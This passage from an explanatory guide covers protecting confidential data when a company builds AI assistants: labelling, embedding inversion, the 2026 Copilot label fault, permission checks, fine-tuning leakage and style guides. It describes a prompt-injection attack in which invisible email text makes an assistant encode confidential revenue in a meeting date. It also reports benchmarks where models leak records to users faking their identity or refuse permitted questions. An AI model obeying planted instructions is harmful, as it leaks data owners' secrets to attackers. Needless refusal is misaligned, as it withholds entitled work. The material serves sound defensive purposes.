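The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than the insurer's chunks. The health-related ones were requests to a chatbot, many of which may have shared stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", so the result doesn't carry over directly to medical notes. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often the method recovered names or numbers, which matter most in a claims file. But even the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose tended to be close to the original in meaning. Elaasar and Lopes also cite a 2023 experiment that recovered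 92% of 32-token texts.

Newer attacks need less preparation. Zero2Text, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs no training and no stolen examples of text paired with embeddings. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen embedding.

One proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that this fails because it changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by scaling every embedding back to length one. Adding random noise does distort the direction, but the search also relies on the direction.

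It is safer to give the index the same protection as the documents it was built from. If an index contains even one Restricted chunk, the whole index is Restricted, and so are its backups and any deleted entries that remain on disk. The insurer can keep Restricted chunks in a separate index so that the other chunks don't need such tight control.

### One claims report, three treatments

Suppose a pipe bursts in Mr Osei's home and the claims officer writes a report with four passages:

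1. "The policy pays for temporary accommodation if the home is unfit to live in."
2. "The kitchen floor and units need replacing, at a cost of £8,200."
3. "Mr Osei slipped on the wet floor and broke his hip. He also takes medication for a heart condition."
4. "Approved: a ground-floor hotel room for six weeks, as he cannot climb stairs."

The first passage is Public, the second Confidential and the third Restricted. The fourth looks like an ordinary payment decision but also reveals something about Mr Osei's health. A finance clerk who has to check the hotel's bill asks the assistant what the insurer agreed to pay for.

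| Treatment | What the clerk can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label the whole file Restricted | Nothing | The clerk has to ask the claims officer |
| Label each passage | Passages 1 and 2, and 4 if someone labels it Confidential | One wrong label reveals his health |
| Make a redacted copy and label it Confidential | Passages 1 and 2, and "Approved: hotel room for six weeks" | Someone has to find every medical detail and keep the copy up to date |

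Labelling the whole file has less of a drawback than it seems to, because anyone can still find passage 1 in the published policy wording. It is the right default for claims files, since a medical detail can turn up in any sentence of a claims report. Labelling passages suits documents with a stable structure, such as a handbook whose owner can mark each section. The software must then cut chunks at the section boundaries, or a chunk could begin in a Public section and end in a Confidential one.

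A redacted copy is worth making when other staff regularly need part of a file. It is also the only one of the three that makes the report fit for a training set, although an editor would have to remove Mr Osei's name and address too. The drawback is that searches can no longer match what the editor removed, so a claims officer who searches for "customer with a broken hip" won't find the redacted copy. Bodea and colleagues note that when a search needs personal information to find the right chunk, the system may have to protect that information after retrieval. The insurer can avoid this problem by keeping the original in the Restricted index, where the claims officer can still search it.

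Redaction has to delete the words. A black box drawn over a line in a PDF may leave the text underneath, where extraction software will find it. Comments and tracked changes can also remain in a file. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) searched the hidden comments in scientific papers' source files for sensitive remarks, such as arguments between co-authors, and argues that pattern rules can't reliably catch them. It compared 25 language models on the task. Their main mistake with personal data was flagging too much, which is better than flagging too little in a tool that suggests redactions to an editor.

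### Harmless facts that are confidential together

Some secrets aren't in any one document. Suppose the insurer holds these three:

- A drying schedule says that the home in claim 4471 will be empty until 20 March.
- A contractor's list says that claim 4471 is at 14 Elm Road.
- A valuation says that the customer in claim 4471 owns jewellery worth £40,000.

Each is fairly harmless alone, but a burglar who had all three would know where to go. If they were in a filing cabinet, someone would have to find all three and notice the connection. A retrieval system may put them in one prompt for anyone who asks about claim 4471.

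The inheritance rule doesn't help here, because if all three documents are Internal, their combination is labelled Internal too. A classifier that reads one document at a time can't detect the problem either. Checking every combination is impractical, because a million passages form about 500 billion pairs, even before counting groups of three. The 2023 NIST draft warns that labels may need updating when an organisation joins data together, but it gives no method for finding the dangerous combinations.

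Owners know their business well enough to list the worst combinations of details. The insurer's list might include an address with the dates when the home is empty, or a customer's name with the name of a hospital department. Software can then check each prompt and each saved summary for these combinations and treat any match as Restricted. Removing the detail that connects the documents also helps. If the contractor only needs an address, the contractor's list can leave out the claim number, so that a search for claim 4471 is less likely to find it.

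### Keeping labels accurate

The largest initial task is labelling the backlog of old files. The insurer should keep these files out of the index until it has labelled them, starting with the folders that staff use most. The 2026 guide by Newhouse and colleagues recommends trying the labelling rules on a small set of files first, so that correcting a rule doesn't mean repeating a full scan. In the guide's demonstrations, four commercial tools each scanned the same 25,884 artificial files, and one tool labelled 10,363 of them as highly sensitive health information. The guide doesn't report how many of these labels were right, so a company should measure a tool's accuracy on a sample of its own files before buying it.

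Documents from other organizations need a new label even if they already have one, because a hospital's "Internal" may mean something different from the insurer's. The 2023 draft advises keeping the original label too, with the sender's name in front, as in "City Hospital: Internal".

Labels also go out of date. A new price list may be Restricted until the day it takes effect and Public from then on. The review date should match such events where possible, so that the owner is reminded to change the label. When the owner lowers it, software can use the source field to find and relabel the document's chunks and translations. A summary that also draws on other documents needs its label worked out again. Medical details stay sensitive, and the insurer should delete them once it no longer has a reason to keep them.

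Labelling documents too high also causes problems. An employee who isn't sure will tend to choose Confidential, since nobody gets blamed for being careful. If most of the handbook is labelled Confidential, the assistant can't answer ordinary questions, and staff may start pasting documents into other chatbots. Owners should have to give a reason for choosing Restricted, and audits should count labels that are too high as errors.

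An audit can be fairly small. Staff draw a random sample from each level, and two people relabel the documents without seeing the existing labels. If they check 300 Public and Internal passages and find none that should be higher, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1%. However, 1% of 600,000 such passages would still be 6,000. Checking the copies is easier because software can compare every chunk's label with its source's and report any that are lower, without sampling or judging the text.

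## Controlling who can get confidential text from a model

A sensitivity label needs something else to enforce it, such as encryption, a permission check in the search software, or a policy that makes an assistant skip files with certain labels. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled Highly Confidential while no rule acts on the label. In Bertram's example, an analyst can open a library of board papers because someone gave a project group access three years ago. The analyst asks Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, about the latest quarter and gets a summary of the papers.

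Copilot can apply two separate checks. According to Microsoft's documentation, every prompt runs with the permissions of the person who typed it, so Copilot can use only items that person is allowed to open. A company can also add a data loss prevention policy, which stops Copilot from processing items with chosen labels even for people who are allowed to open them. In early 2026 this policy failed while, by Microsoft's account, the permission check kept working.

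### The Copilot fault

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite a policy against it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which the company attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to be unaffected. The Stack, a technology news site that saw a log of Microsoft's alerts, reports that the company found the cause and began sending out a fix within three hours of logging the problem. On 19 February, Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach some customers.

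Microsoft told The Stack that Copilot Chat could return text from labelled emails that users had written and that were in their own Drafts or Sent Items. It said that nobody gained access to information they weren't "already authorized to see", and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The second claim is overstated, since Copilot was ignoring a policy that customers had set. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that sent threads also exposed the incoming emails quoted in them, though the user would normally have been able to read those too.

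Microsoft's public notices don't give the date the fault was introduced or the number of customers and emails affected, according to TechInformed. The company also didn't answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed internal boundaries.

If Microsoft's account is right, a claims officer at the insurer could have got summaries only of emails in her own folders. That is much less serious than showing the summaries to a colleague, but it still matters because the insurer might have promised a hospital that no AI system would process its letters, or the officer might paste an unlabelled summary into an email to someone else.

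A simple test can catch this kind of fault. After Microsoft had fixed the fault, the writer at Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The insurer could repeat this test in each folder after every software update.

### Gaps in label policies

Label policies have gaps even when they work as designed. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Copilot policy covers emails sent since 1 January 2025, but not older ones or calendar invitations. It doesn't scan files that users upload into a prompt, and policy changes can take four hours to reach Copilot. A blocked file can still appear in an answer's citations, where a title like "Claims team redundancies, March" reveals the main point. The documentation also says that the policy protects only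 files in two Microsoft storage services, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension to files stored elsewhere when people use Copilot in Word, Excel or PowerPoint.

Encryption gives stronger protection. A label can encrypt a file and give a user the right to view it but not to extract its text. Microsoft says Copilot then won't summarise the file but can offer a link to it. Bertram notes that this protection stays with the file wherever it goes, while the label policy affects only Copilot. But those users can't copy text out of the file either, which seems acceptable for a fraud investigation but would make the claims handbook frustrating to use.

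### Checking permissions during retrieval

A retrieval system can check permissions before it searches, after it searches or before it displays the answer. All three checks depend on each document's access control list. Storing groups in the index and looking up their members at each search is usually better than storing individual names. If an officer leaves the fraud team, removing her from the team's group cuts off her access to all the group's documents. If the index stores names, software has to update every chunk that lists her.

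**Before the search**, the software can exclude every chunk the user isn't allowed to read. This is the strongest of the three options because forbidden text never reaches the prompt. It fails when the access lists are wrong. A list copied into the index last night won't reflect a change made this morning, and many lists gave too many people access from the start.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Copilot could do this without bypassing any permissions if someone had shared the file with the whole company. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John he had seen many cases of agents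 revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it.

Bargury explains that companies relied on search being tedious. An employee might have had access to the salary file for years without finding it among thousands of folders, but an assistant can find it in seconds. The insurer should therefore review its broadest permissions before connecting the assistant, starting with files shared with everyone.

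**After the search**, which covers the whole index, the software can discard the chunks the user can't read. This often leaves the model with too little text. If the software fetches ten chunks and nine are Restricted, the model gets only one, even if the next ten were all permitted. A curious clerk who saw a message such as "nine results hidden" would also learn that the insurer holds restricted material about a customer. This check works better as an addition to the earlier one. The software can look up current permissions for the few selected chunks in the system that holds the original files, in case the permission lists in the index are out of date.

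Before showing an answer, the software can scan it for things like claim numbers and diagnoses. Bhatt and colleagues object that such a scanner can't tell whether the answer came from documents the user isn't allowed to read. "She should be walking again by June" contains no name or number, but it may still reveal what was in a medical file. It is more reliable to keep the key of every chunk in the prompt and show the answer only if the user may read all of those chunks. Even this check can't detect text that the model learned in fine-tuning, because that text has no key.

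### Answers that several people will read

An assistant that checks only the permissions of the person asking can still reveal secrets to someone else who receives what it writes. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. In invisible text, he adds an instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

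The assistant used only documents that Alice may read, so a check on her permissions wouldn't stop the attack. Nor would a scan of the reply, which contains only an ordinary date. Bhatt and colleagues' solution is to check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer:

allowed sources = the documents that every reader may open

If Alice copies Charlie into the reply, the software has to check his permissions too. For a shared document, it has to check the permissions of everyone who can read it. When a useful passage fails the check, the assistant can ask Alice for permission to use it. The request should show her the passage, because nothing in the draft would alert her to a problem. An assistant that sends emails without review has to leave the passage out.

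The insurer will often write to people who aren't in its staff directory. For a reply to Mrs Lindqvist, the allowed sources might be Public documents, her own policy and letters the insurer has already sent her. The model couldn't use an internal note about whether her claim looks suspicious, even though the officer writing to her may read it. The more people an email goes to, the fewer sources it can use, and a message to the whole company might be limited to the handbook.

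The check can't cover people who receive the answer later. If an officer saves the answer as a file, the file should inherit its sources' label. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited the highest label among their sources since July 2026. This helps with saved reports, but it doesn't stop someone from reading a paragraph aloud or typing it into another program.

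### What a tuned model can reveal

A permission check on documents can't control what a model learned from them in fine-tuning. The most obvious risk is memorisation, since even one memorised sentence can cause harm. Borkar and colleagues measured memorisation in emails and chats.

Bhatt and colleagues emphasise that a model can also reveal information without repeating a sentence from its training text. Suppose the insurer trains a model on its personnel files. Someone in sales, with no intention of attacking the model, asks it to draft an advertisement for a claims officer, and it writes "£38,000 to £44,000" because those are the confidential salary bands. Software that compares the answer with the training text might find no match, because the wording is new. Bhatt and colleagues argue that such leaks follow from the purpose of fine-tuning, which is to make a model absorb patterns in the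 data, but they don't measure how often the leaks happen.

Deliberate attacks take two main forms. In an extraction attack, someone tries prompts that might make the model produce its training text. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a text tests whether the model was trained on it, for example by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. An employee who had heard a rumour about redundancies could write several versions of the announcement and see which one the model predicts best.

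### Matching training documents to readers

Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, only people with permission to read every training document may use the tuned model. The model can still repeat or paraphrase confidential text, but if the access lists are correct, it does so only to people who could have opened the source.

Under the rule, the company decides which documents and readers to combine. If it knows who will use the model, it can use the access lists to select the documents that all of them may read. If it doesn't know, it needs a way to balance the number of documents against the number of users.

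Bhatt and colleagues represent this problem as a graph in which each document and each group of readers is a point, and a line joins each group to every document it may open. A safe combination is a biclique, a set of documents and a set of groups in which every group may open every document. The method looks for a biclique with as many lines as possible, where the number of lines is the number of documents multiplied by the number of groups.

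Suppose the insurer has five documents. Sales, Legal and HR may all read the handbook. Sales and Legal may read the price list and the contracts, only Legal may read the legal advice, and only HR may read the salary bands. The method takes each distinct access list in turn and finds every document that all the groups on it may read:

| Access list | Documents all these groups may read | Score |
|---|---|---|
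| Sales, Legal, HR | Handbook | 3 groups × 1 document = 3 |
| Sales, Legal | Handbook, price list, contracts | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Legal | Handbook, price list, contracts, legal advice | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| HR | Handbook, salary bands | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Sales and Legal can share a model trained on the handbook, the price list and the contracts. If the insurer wants HR to use the same model, it can train that model only on the handbook, so Sales and Legal lose two-thirds of their training documents.

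The published method also has a step that adds any other group allowed to read all the chosen documents. This step never adds a group, because the chosen documents always include one with exactly the access list the method started from, and nobody outside that list can read that document. A company can therefore skip the step and score each access list it already has.

This shortcut doesn't always find the best combination. Suppose Sales shares ten documents with Legal, ten others with HR and ten others with Finance. Each of those access lists scores 2 × 10 = 20. A list containing only Sales would score 30, since Sales can read all 30 documents, but the shortcut doesn't test it because no document has that list. Checking every combination would avoid the problem, but the number of combinations grows too fast for a large company. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to work well where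 a few access lists govern most documents, which is probably true of the insurer.

The score can also be misleading because it counts a legal team of four and a sales team of 300 as one group each, and counts a canteen menu as much as the claims handbook. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding weights as a future improvement. The insurer could start by counting people instead of groups and leaving out documents that wouldn't teach the model anything useful.

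Permissions also change after training. If the insurer restricts one contract to Legal, Sales must lose access to the whole model until someone retrains it without that contract. Mistakes in the permission lists are also worse here than in retrieval. If someone has accidentally shared a redundancy plan with the whole company, the method will treat it as suitable for a company-wide model. Correcting the permission later will hide the plan from unauthorised searches, but the model will still have been trained on it. The insurer should therefore have the owners approve the final list of training documents instead of relying on permissions alone.

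Everyone who will see an answer must be cleared for the model as well as for the retrieved documents. When Legal writes to a customer, for example, the customer isn't cleared for Legal's own model, so the assistant has to switch to a general model that hasn't been trained on confidential text.

### Keeping more of the training data

The rule can exclude a lot of useful text, and training a separate model for each group costs money. Microsoft sells the method as part of its fine-tuning product, Copilot Tuning, so Bhatt and colleagues aren't neutral about it. They reject three alternatives that would let a company train on more documents, but their objections are stronger for some kinds of data than for others.

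Deduplication removes repeated text. Bhatt and colleagues accept that this makes memorisation less likely but object that it guarantees nothing, because a model may still memorise a secret that appears only once. The best argument for deduplication is that it takes little effort and removes mostly text that nobody will miss. The insurer doesn't need 5,000 copies of the same disclaimer in its chats, so it should deduplicate them, but it shouldn't give more people access to the model as a result.

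Scrubbing removes names, addresses and other personal details, but many company secrets aren't personal details. A takeover plan is still confidential after every name is removed. Scrubbing is much more useful for customer chats, where personal details make up most of the confidential information.

The two approaches can also work together. Once an editor has removed Mrs Lindqvist's details and rewritten the chat, the new document can have its own label and access list. If its owner approves it for publication, the insurer can use it to train a public assistant without breaking Bhatt and colleagues' rule. The guarantee then depends on how well the editor has made the chat anonymous, which may be harder for a fire that was in the local news than for a burst tank.

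Differential privacy is the only one of the three with a mathematical guarantee. The training software limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if that example had been missing. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

A is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible models. A smaller ε means better protection. With ε = 1, including the record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee.

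Bhatt and colleagues object that useful models often need a large ε. They also point out that the guarantee protects one record at a time, while a company's secrets may be spread across many records. For k related records, the limit becomes e^(kε). If a customer had ten chats and the insurer used ε = 1, the limit for all ten would be a factor of about 22,000.

This objection is convincing for the salary bands, which may affect hundreds of personnel files. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn patterns common to many records, and the confidential salary bands are such a pattern. The objection is less convincing for Mrs Lindqvist, who has one chat among 20,000. The insurer could also treat all of a customer's chats as one record, so that the guarantee covers the customer, although this usually requires more noise. The formula describes the worst case, so actual leakage may be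 much lower.

For contracts, personnel files and other business secrets, the insurer should follow the access rule even if it loses training data. It can still make all of those documents available through retrieval, because each search has its own permission check. For customer chats, careful rewriting is better, and differential privacy can add protection if the loss of quality is small.

### Asking a model to apply the rules

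A company could also put confidential text into the prompt, tell the model who may see what, and rely on it to refuse everyone else. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) argue that models need some of this ability because many files mix public and sensitive information, and because a model can piece secrets together from harmless passages. They want this ability to supplement ordinary access controls, not replace them.

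The test used records for 45,233 fictional employees. Each prompt contained the name of the employee asking, the record of the person the question was about and five other people's records. Only an employee, their supervisor and HR were allowed to see that employee's data. The model had to give either the requested fact or a fixed refusal, so software could grade nearly all of the answers. Each of seven models answered 10,500 questions, about half of them forbidden.

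| Model | Forbidden questions answered | Permitted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| Grok-2 | 33.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 13.6% |
| Phi-4 | 47.3% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen-32B | 55.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 2.0% |

GPT-4o mini had a low leak rate partly because, in 48% of the forbidden cases, it gave a wrong fact or a badly formatted answer instead of refusing correctly. Llama 3.3 rarely refused permitted questions because it rarely refused any question.

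The results also depended on the kind of fact. Llama 3.3 handled 97% of ordinary salary questions correctly, but only 49% to 57% of questions about other details, such as someone's age or department. A model that answered everyone would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored nearly 100% on salaries and 61% to 74% on the rest. The models may have protected what people usually consider private instead of following the written rule. This would be a problem for the insurer, which has to protect harmless-looking facts such as the dates when a home will be empty.

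Users could obtain even salaries by lying about who they were. Some test questions imitated the line in the prompt that confirmed the user's identity, claiming that the system had verified the user as a different employee. GPT-4o responded correctly to fewer than half of these questions, and the DeepSeek model to 14%. The company's login system should establish who is asking, and nothing the user types should be able to change that identity.

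All seven models are old, and current ones may do much better, so these rates aren't a reliable guide to how a new assistant will behave. But even a low leak rate can be too high, because users can try again. If a model leaked in 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding. Trying again doesn't get past a search filter that excludes the document, because the filter gives the same result every time.

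*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses models to filter the questions sent to a retrieval system and the answers it returns. One filter uses a description of each role to check whether someone in the user's role may ask the question. Another checks the answer before the user sees it. The software also adds the role to the search query and blocks answers that the retrieved text doesn't support. An administrator can change the rules by rewriting a role description in plain English, without retraining a model or relabelling documents.

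The researchers tested this on 603 descriptions of spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a wizard may use some spells and a cleric others. They wrote 389 questions, of which the system should have blocked 261. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a plain filter that matched the user's role with tags on each document. Accuracy makes the two look closer than they are. These error rates follow from the published precision and recall:

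| Method with Qwen2.5-14B | Forbidden questions let through | Permitted questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks the question | 40% | 25% |
| Model checks the answer | 13% | 29% |
| Both | 9% | 28% |
| Plain role filter | 2% | 25% |

The model-based filters let through more than four times as many forbidden questions as the plain filter and blocked slightly more permitted ones. The best place for a single check also varied. With DeepSeek-r1, checking only the question caught 85% of forbidden requests, while checking only the answer caught 44%.

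The plain filter would probably do better at the insurer. Some of its failures happened because the models had learned about the game in pretraining and answered without using the documents. A general model hasn't been trained on the insurer's claims files, so it can't reveal their contents if the search withholds them. However, a model fine-tuned on those files could fail in the same way. Real permissions are also more complicated than a game's character classes. Lorenzo and colleagues didn't measure how much their extra steps slow the system down.

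If the insurer uses a model as a filter, the model should run after the ordinary permission check and only be able to block text. A filtering mistake could then deny an officer a document she needs, and she could report the error, but it couldn't give her a document that her permissions exclude.

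## Writing a style guide for training examples and answers

A style guide is a set of written rules for tone, wording, structure and refusals. The insurer needs one before anyone edits a chat, because if editors have different ideas of politeness, a model trained on their work will learn a mixture of them.

### What the guide has to settle

The insurer's guide could start with nine rules:

| Subject | Rule |
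|---|---|
| Tone | If the question is about a loss or injury, acknowledge it in one short sentence. Otherwise start with the answer. No exclamation marks, jokes or compliments. |
| Reading level | Keep sentences to 25 words. Explain insurance terms. |
| Length | Answer within the first two sentences. Stop at 100 words unless the customer wants detail. |
| Sources | Name the document and section behind any statement about cover. Add no facts of your own. |
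| Uncertainty | If the documents don't settle the question, write "I don't know", name the missing fact and offer a way to find out. |
| Disagreement | If the customer is mistaken, give the correct fact and its source once, then explain how to complain. If the customer is right, correct the answer. |
| Refusals | Decline only the part that isn't allowed, give the reason in one sentence and offer what is allowed. |
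| Handover | Offer a person if the customer asks for one, reports an injury or disputes a decision. Promise only what the assistant can arrange. |
| Personal details | Delete names, addresses and claim numbers from training examples. |

Many guides set a readability score instead of a sentence limit. The usual one is Flesch reading ease, on which higher scores mean easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

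Models often miss this target. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on business writing tasks with up to 20 rules each. More than 99% of answers kept to a 25-word sentence limit, but only 42% to 81% scored between 70 and 80 on the Flesch scale. The marking was lenient, since an answer needed only half marks to pass a rule. Most models also missed the Flesch target more often when they had to use particular keywords, which is a problem for an insurer that has to use terms like "accidental damage".

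Some rules will conflict. A customer with water pouring through the ceiling needs "Turn off the water at the stopcock" before any sympathy. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes instructions for a grading model that give every rule a level of authority. A rule stops applying when it conflicts with a higher one, and context alone can override the lowest rules. The insurer could put rules on safety and personal details at the top, sources and handover next, and tone and length at the bottom.

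### Making "be friendly" a usable rule

Staff can find out what a vague rule means in practice by asking two editors to apply it separately to the same 20 replies. Under "be friendly", one editor might add "Hope you're having a lovely day!" while the other only adds the customer's first name. Each difference shows a decision that the rule left open.

The tone rule in the table states when to be sympathetic, how much to write and what to leave out. The editors then mark 50 new replies as passing or failing, and staff calculate kappa, the measure of agreement used for manipulation. They discuss every disagreement. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm moving out because of my divorce. Can you change my address?" One editor wants to acknowledge the divorce and the other finds that intrusive. The guide's owner decides that the reply should start with the answer, because the question is about an address,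 and adds the case to the guide as an example. A few borderline cases like this probably help editors more than a longer definition would.

### One chat, edited

Mrs Lindqvist's original message read:

"Hi, it's Karin Lindqvist, claim 5527. My water heater burst last night and the hall carpet is soaked. It's 12 years old. Your brochure says you cover every heater so you have to pay!!"

The agent replied:

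"Hi Karin! So so sorry, what a nightmare!! As per the T&Cs we do not cover damage from a burst water heater more than ten years old. The brochure is probably just out of date. I'm sure the carpet will be fine under your contents cover though. Someone will call you back today. Anything else I can help with? :)"

The editor first checks the age limit against the current policy wording and finds it in section 7. The edits are:

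| Original text | Edit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "it's Karin Lindqvist, claim 5527" | Delete | Personal details |
| "so you have to pay!!" | Keep, because the assistant will meet angry customers | None |
| "So so sorry, what a nightmare!!" | "I'm sorry about the damage to your hall." | Tone |
| "As per the T&Cs we do not cover..." | Say it in plain words and name the section | Reading level, sources |
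| "The brochure is probably just out of date." | Explain how to complain | Uncertainty, disagreement |
| "I'm sure the carpet will be fine..." | Delete, because no document supports it | Sources |
| "Someone will call you back today." | Offer a transfer, which the assistant can arrange | Handover |
| "Anything else I can help with? :)" | Delete | Length |

The finished training example has three parts. The first is the passage from section 7, placed in the prompt as the search software would place it. The second is the customer's message without her name and claim number. The third is the new reply:

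"I'm sorry about the damage to your hall. Your policy doesn't cover it, because the water heater is more than ten years old (policy wording, section 7). If our brochure promised something different, you can make a complaint. Would you like me to transfer you to the complaints team?"

The training set also needs refusals, partly because fine-tuning on nothing but direct answers can weaken the ones a model already has. Suppose a customer asks whether her neighbour has claimed for a leak that came through the customer's ceiling. A good reply would be:

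"I can't discuss another customer's claims because they're private. You can claim for your ceiling on your own policy, and I can start that now. When did you first notice the leak?"

An example of not knowing needs passages that fail to answer the question. If a customer asks about a heat pump and the retrieved sections mention only boilers and water heaters, the reply could be:

"I don't know whether your policy covers a heat pump. The sections I have mention boilers and water heaters, but not heat pumps. I can send your question to an underwriter, who decides what we insure."

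### How many examples a style needs

The idea that a few good examples are enough comes largely from *LIMA* (2023), in which researchers fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got competitive answers to a wide range of prompts. Their explanation, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. They also warned that such examples take a lot of effort to write, and that an unlucky or hostile prompt could still produce a weak answer.

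Later work supports the claim for style. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained models to answer as if speaking aloud. They had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia, then simplify each answer until it scored at least 75 for reading ease. In the final test, an answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60.

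| Model | Prompt only | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, good training settings | 21.6% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, poor training settings | 32.9% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 46.1% |

A hundred examples produced most of the effect, but the last row shows that even 9,000 can be wasted if the settings are badly chosen. The study tested only one style, on small models that are now old, and its reading-ease formula doesn't measure whether an answer is warm or curt. Restack, which sponsored the study, sells software for running tuned models.

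Other studies have narrowed LIMA's claim. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that surface-level changes were enough to make a model safe and non-toxic, but left a gap on mathematics and truthfulness. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so supporters and critics were often debating different things.

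*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with four billion weights. One was trained on 3,468 examples and the other on a much larger public collection. The first obeyed every checkable instruction in 57.5% of prompts, and the second did so in 71.7%. But when they wrote biographies, only about 35% of the claims from either version were correct.

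For the insurer, this favours choosing the 1,000 most useful chats and editing them well. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 330 hours, a fifth of the time needed to read all 20,000. The model would also be trained on far fewer customers' words.

### Confidence without knowledge

An example teaches a model how to answer as well as what to answer. If the agent in a training chat states an age limit that appears neither in the model's earlier training data nor earlier in the chat, training rewards the model for producing a precise number without a source. The model may then make up a number in the same calm and helpful tone when a customer asks about something else, such as heat pumps.

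Becker and colleagues tested this by controlling how many of the facts in the training answers the model already knew. A second model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual one. Qwen3-4B answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a correct answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. The researchers then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals:

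| Known facts in the training answers | Correct claims, mixed topics | Correct claims, biographies | Biographies refused, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Training on answers in which the model knew half the facts worked no better than training on answers in which it knew none. Training on answers in which it knew all the facts did bring a gain, but the model refused far more often and made only 2,679 correct claims in its biographies, compared with 4,268 when it knew half. In the main experiment, the model trained on rewritten answers also refused 30 of 541 ordinary writing tasks.

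Fabrication may also come from interference, in which learning a new fact damages similar facts that the model already had. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes many errors to this effect. A company that doesn't need to teach new facts, such as an insurer that only wants to teach a style, can reduce interference by freezing some of the weights during fine-tuning.

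Adding "I don't know" to the training answers doesn't reliably prevent hallucination. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports that a model trained to admit ignorance did so appropriately only 56.7% of the time, and concludes that the model had learned the wording without learning the limits of its knowledge.

Pretraining data contains almost nothing about the insurer's policies, so the edited example includes the passage from section 7. Becker and colleagues count only claims that the model must supply from memory, so a claim already in the prompt causes no mismatch. They also cite 2025 research in which removing training answers that strayed from the retrieved text made a model more faithful to its sources. An editor can check each example by underlining every fact in the reply and finding it in the passage. Including pairs of examples with the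 same question should also help. One example in each pair would have the right passage and an answer, and the other would have an irrelevant passage and the reply "I don't know".

### Source documents, prompt or weights

The insurer can apply its guide in three places:

| Place | Cost | Consistency | Changing a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to staff who write source documents | Writers' time, but nothing per answer | Varies between writers, and the model may rephrase their text | New documents can follow it at once, but old ones need rewriting |
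| Prompt | Little to set up, but extra tokens for every answer | Good for a few rules, poor for dozens | Minutes, plus testing |
| Fine-tuning examples | Hundreds of hours of editing, plus training | High for a style that every example shows | Edit the examples and train again |

Instructions to document writers control tone the least, but they can prevent problems that the other two can't fix. If a handbook section omits who handles exceptions, prompting won't help the assistant direct a customer to the right team.

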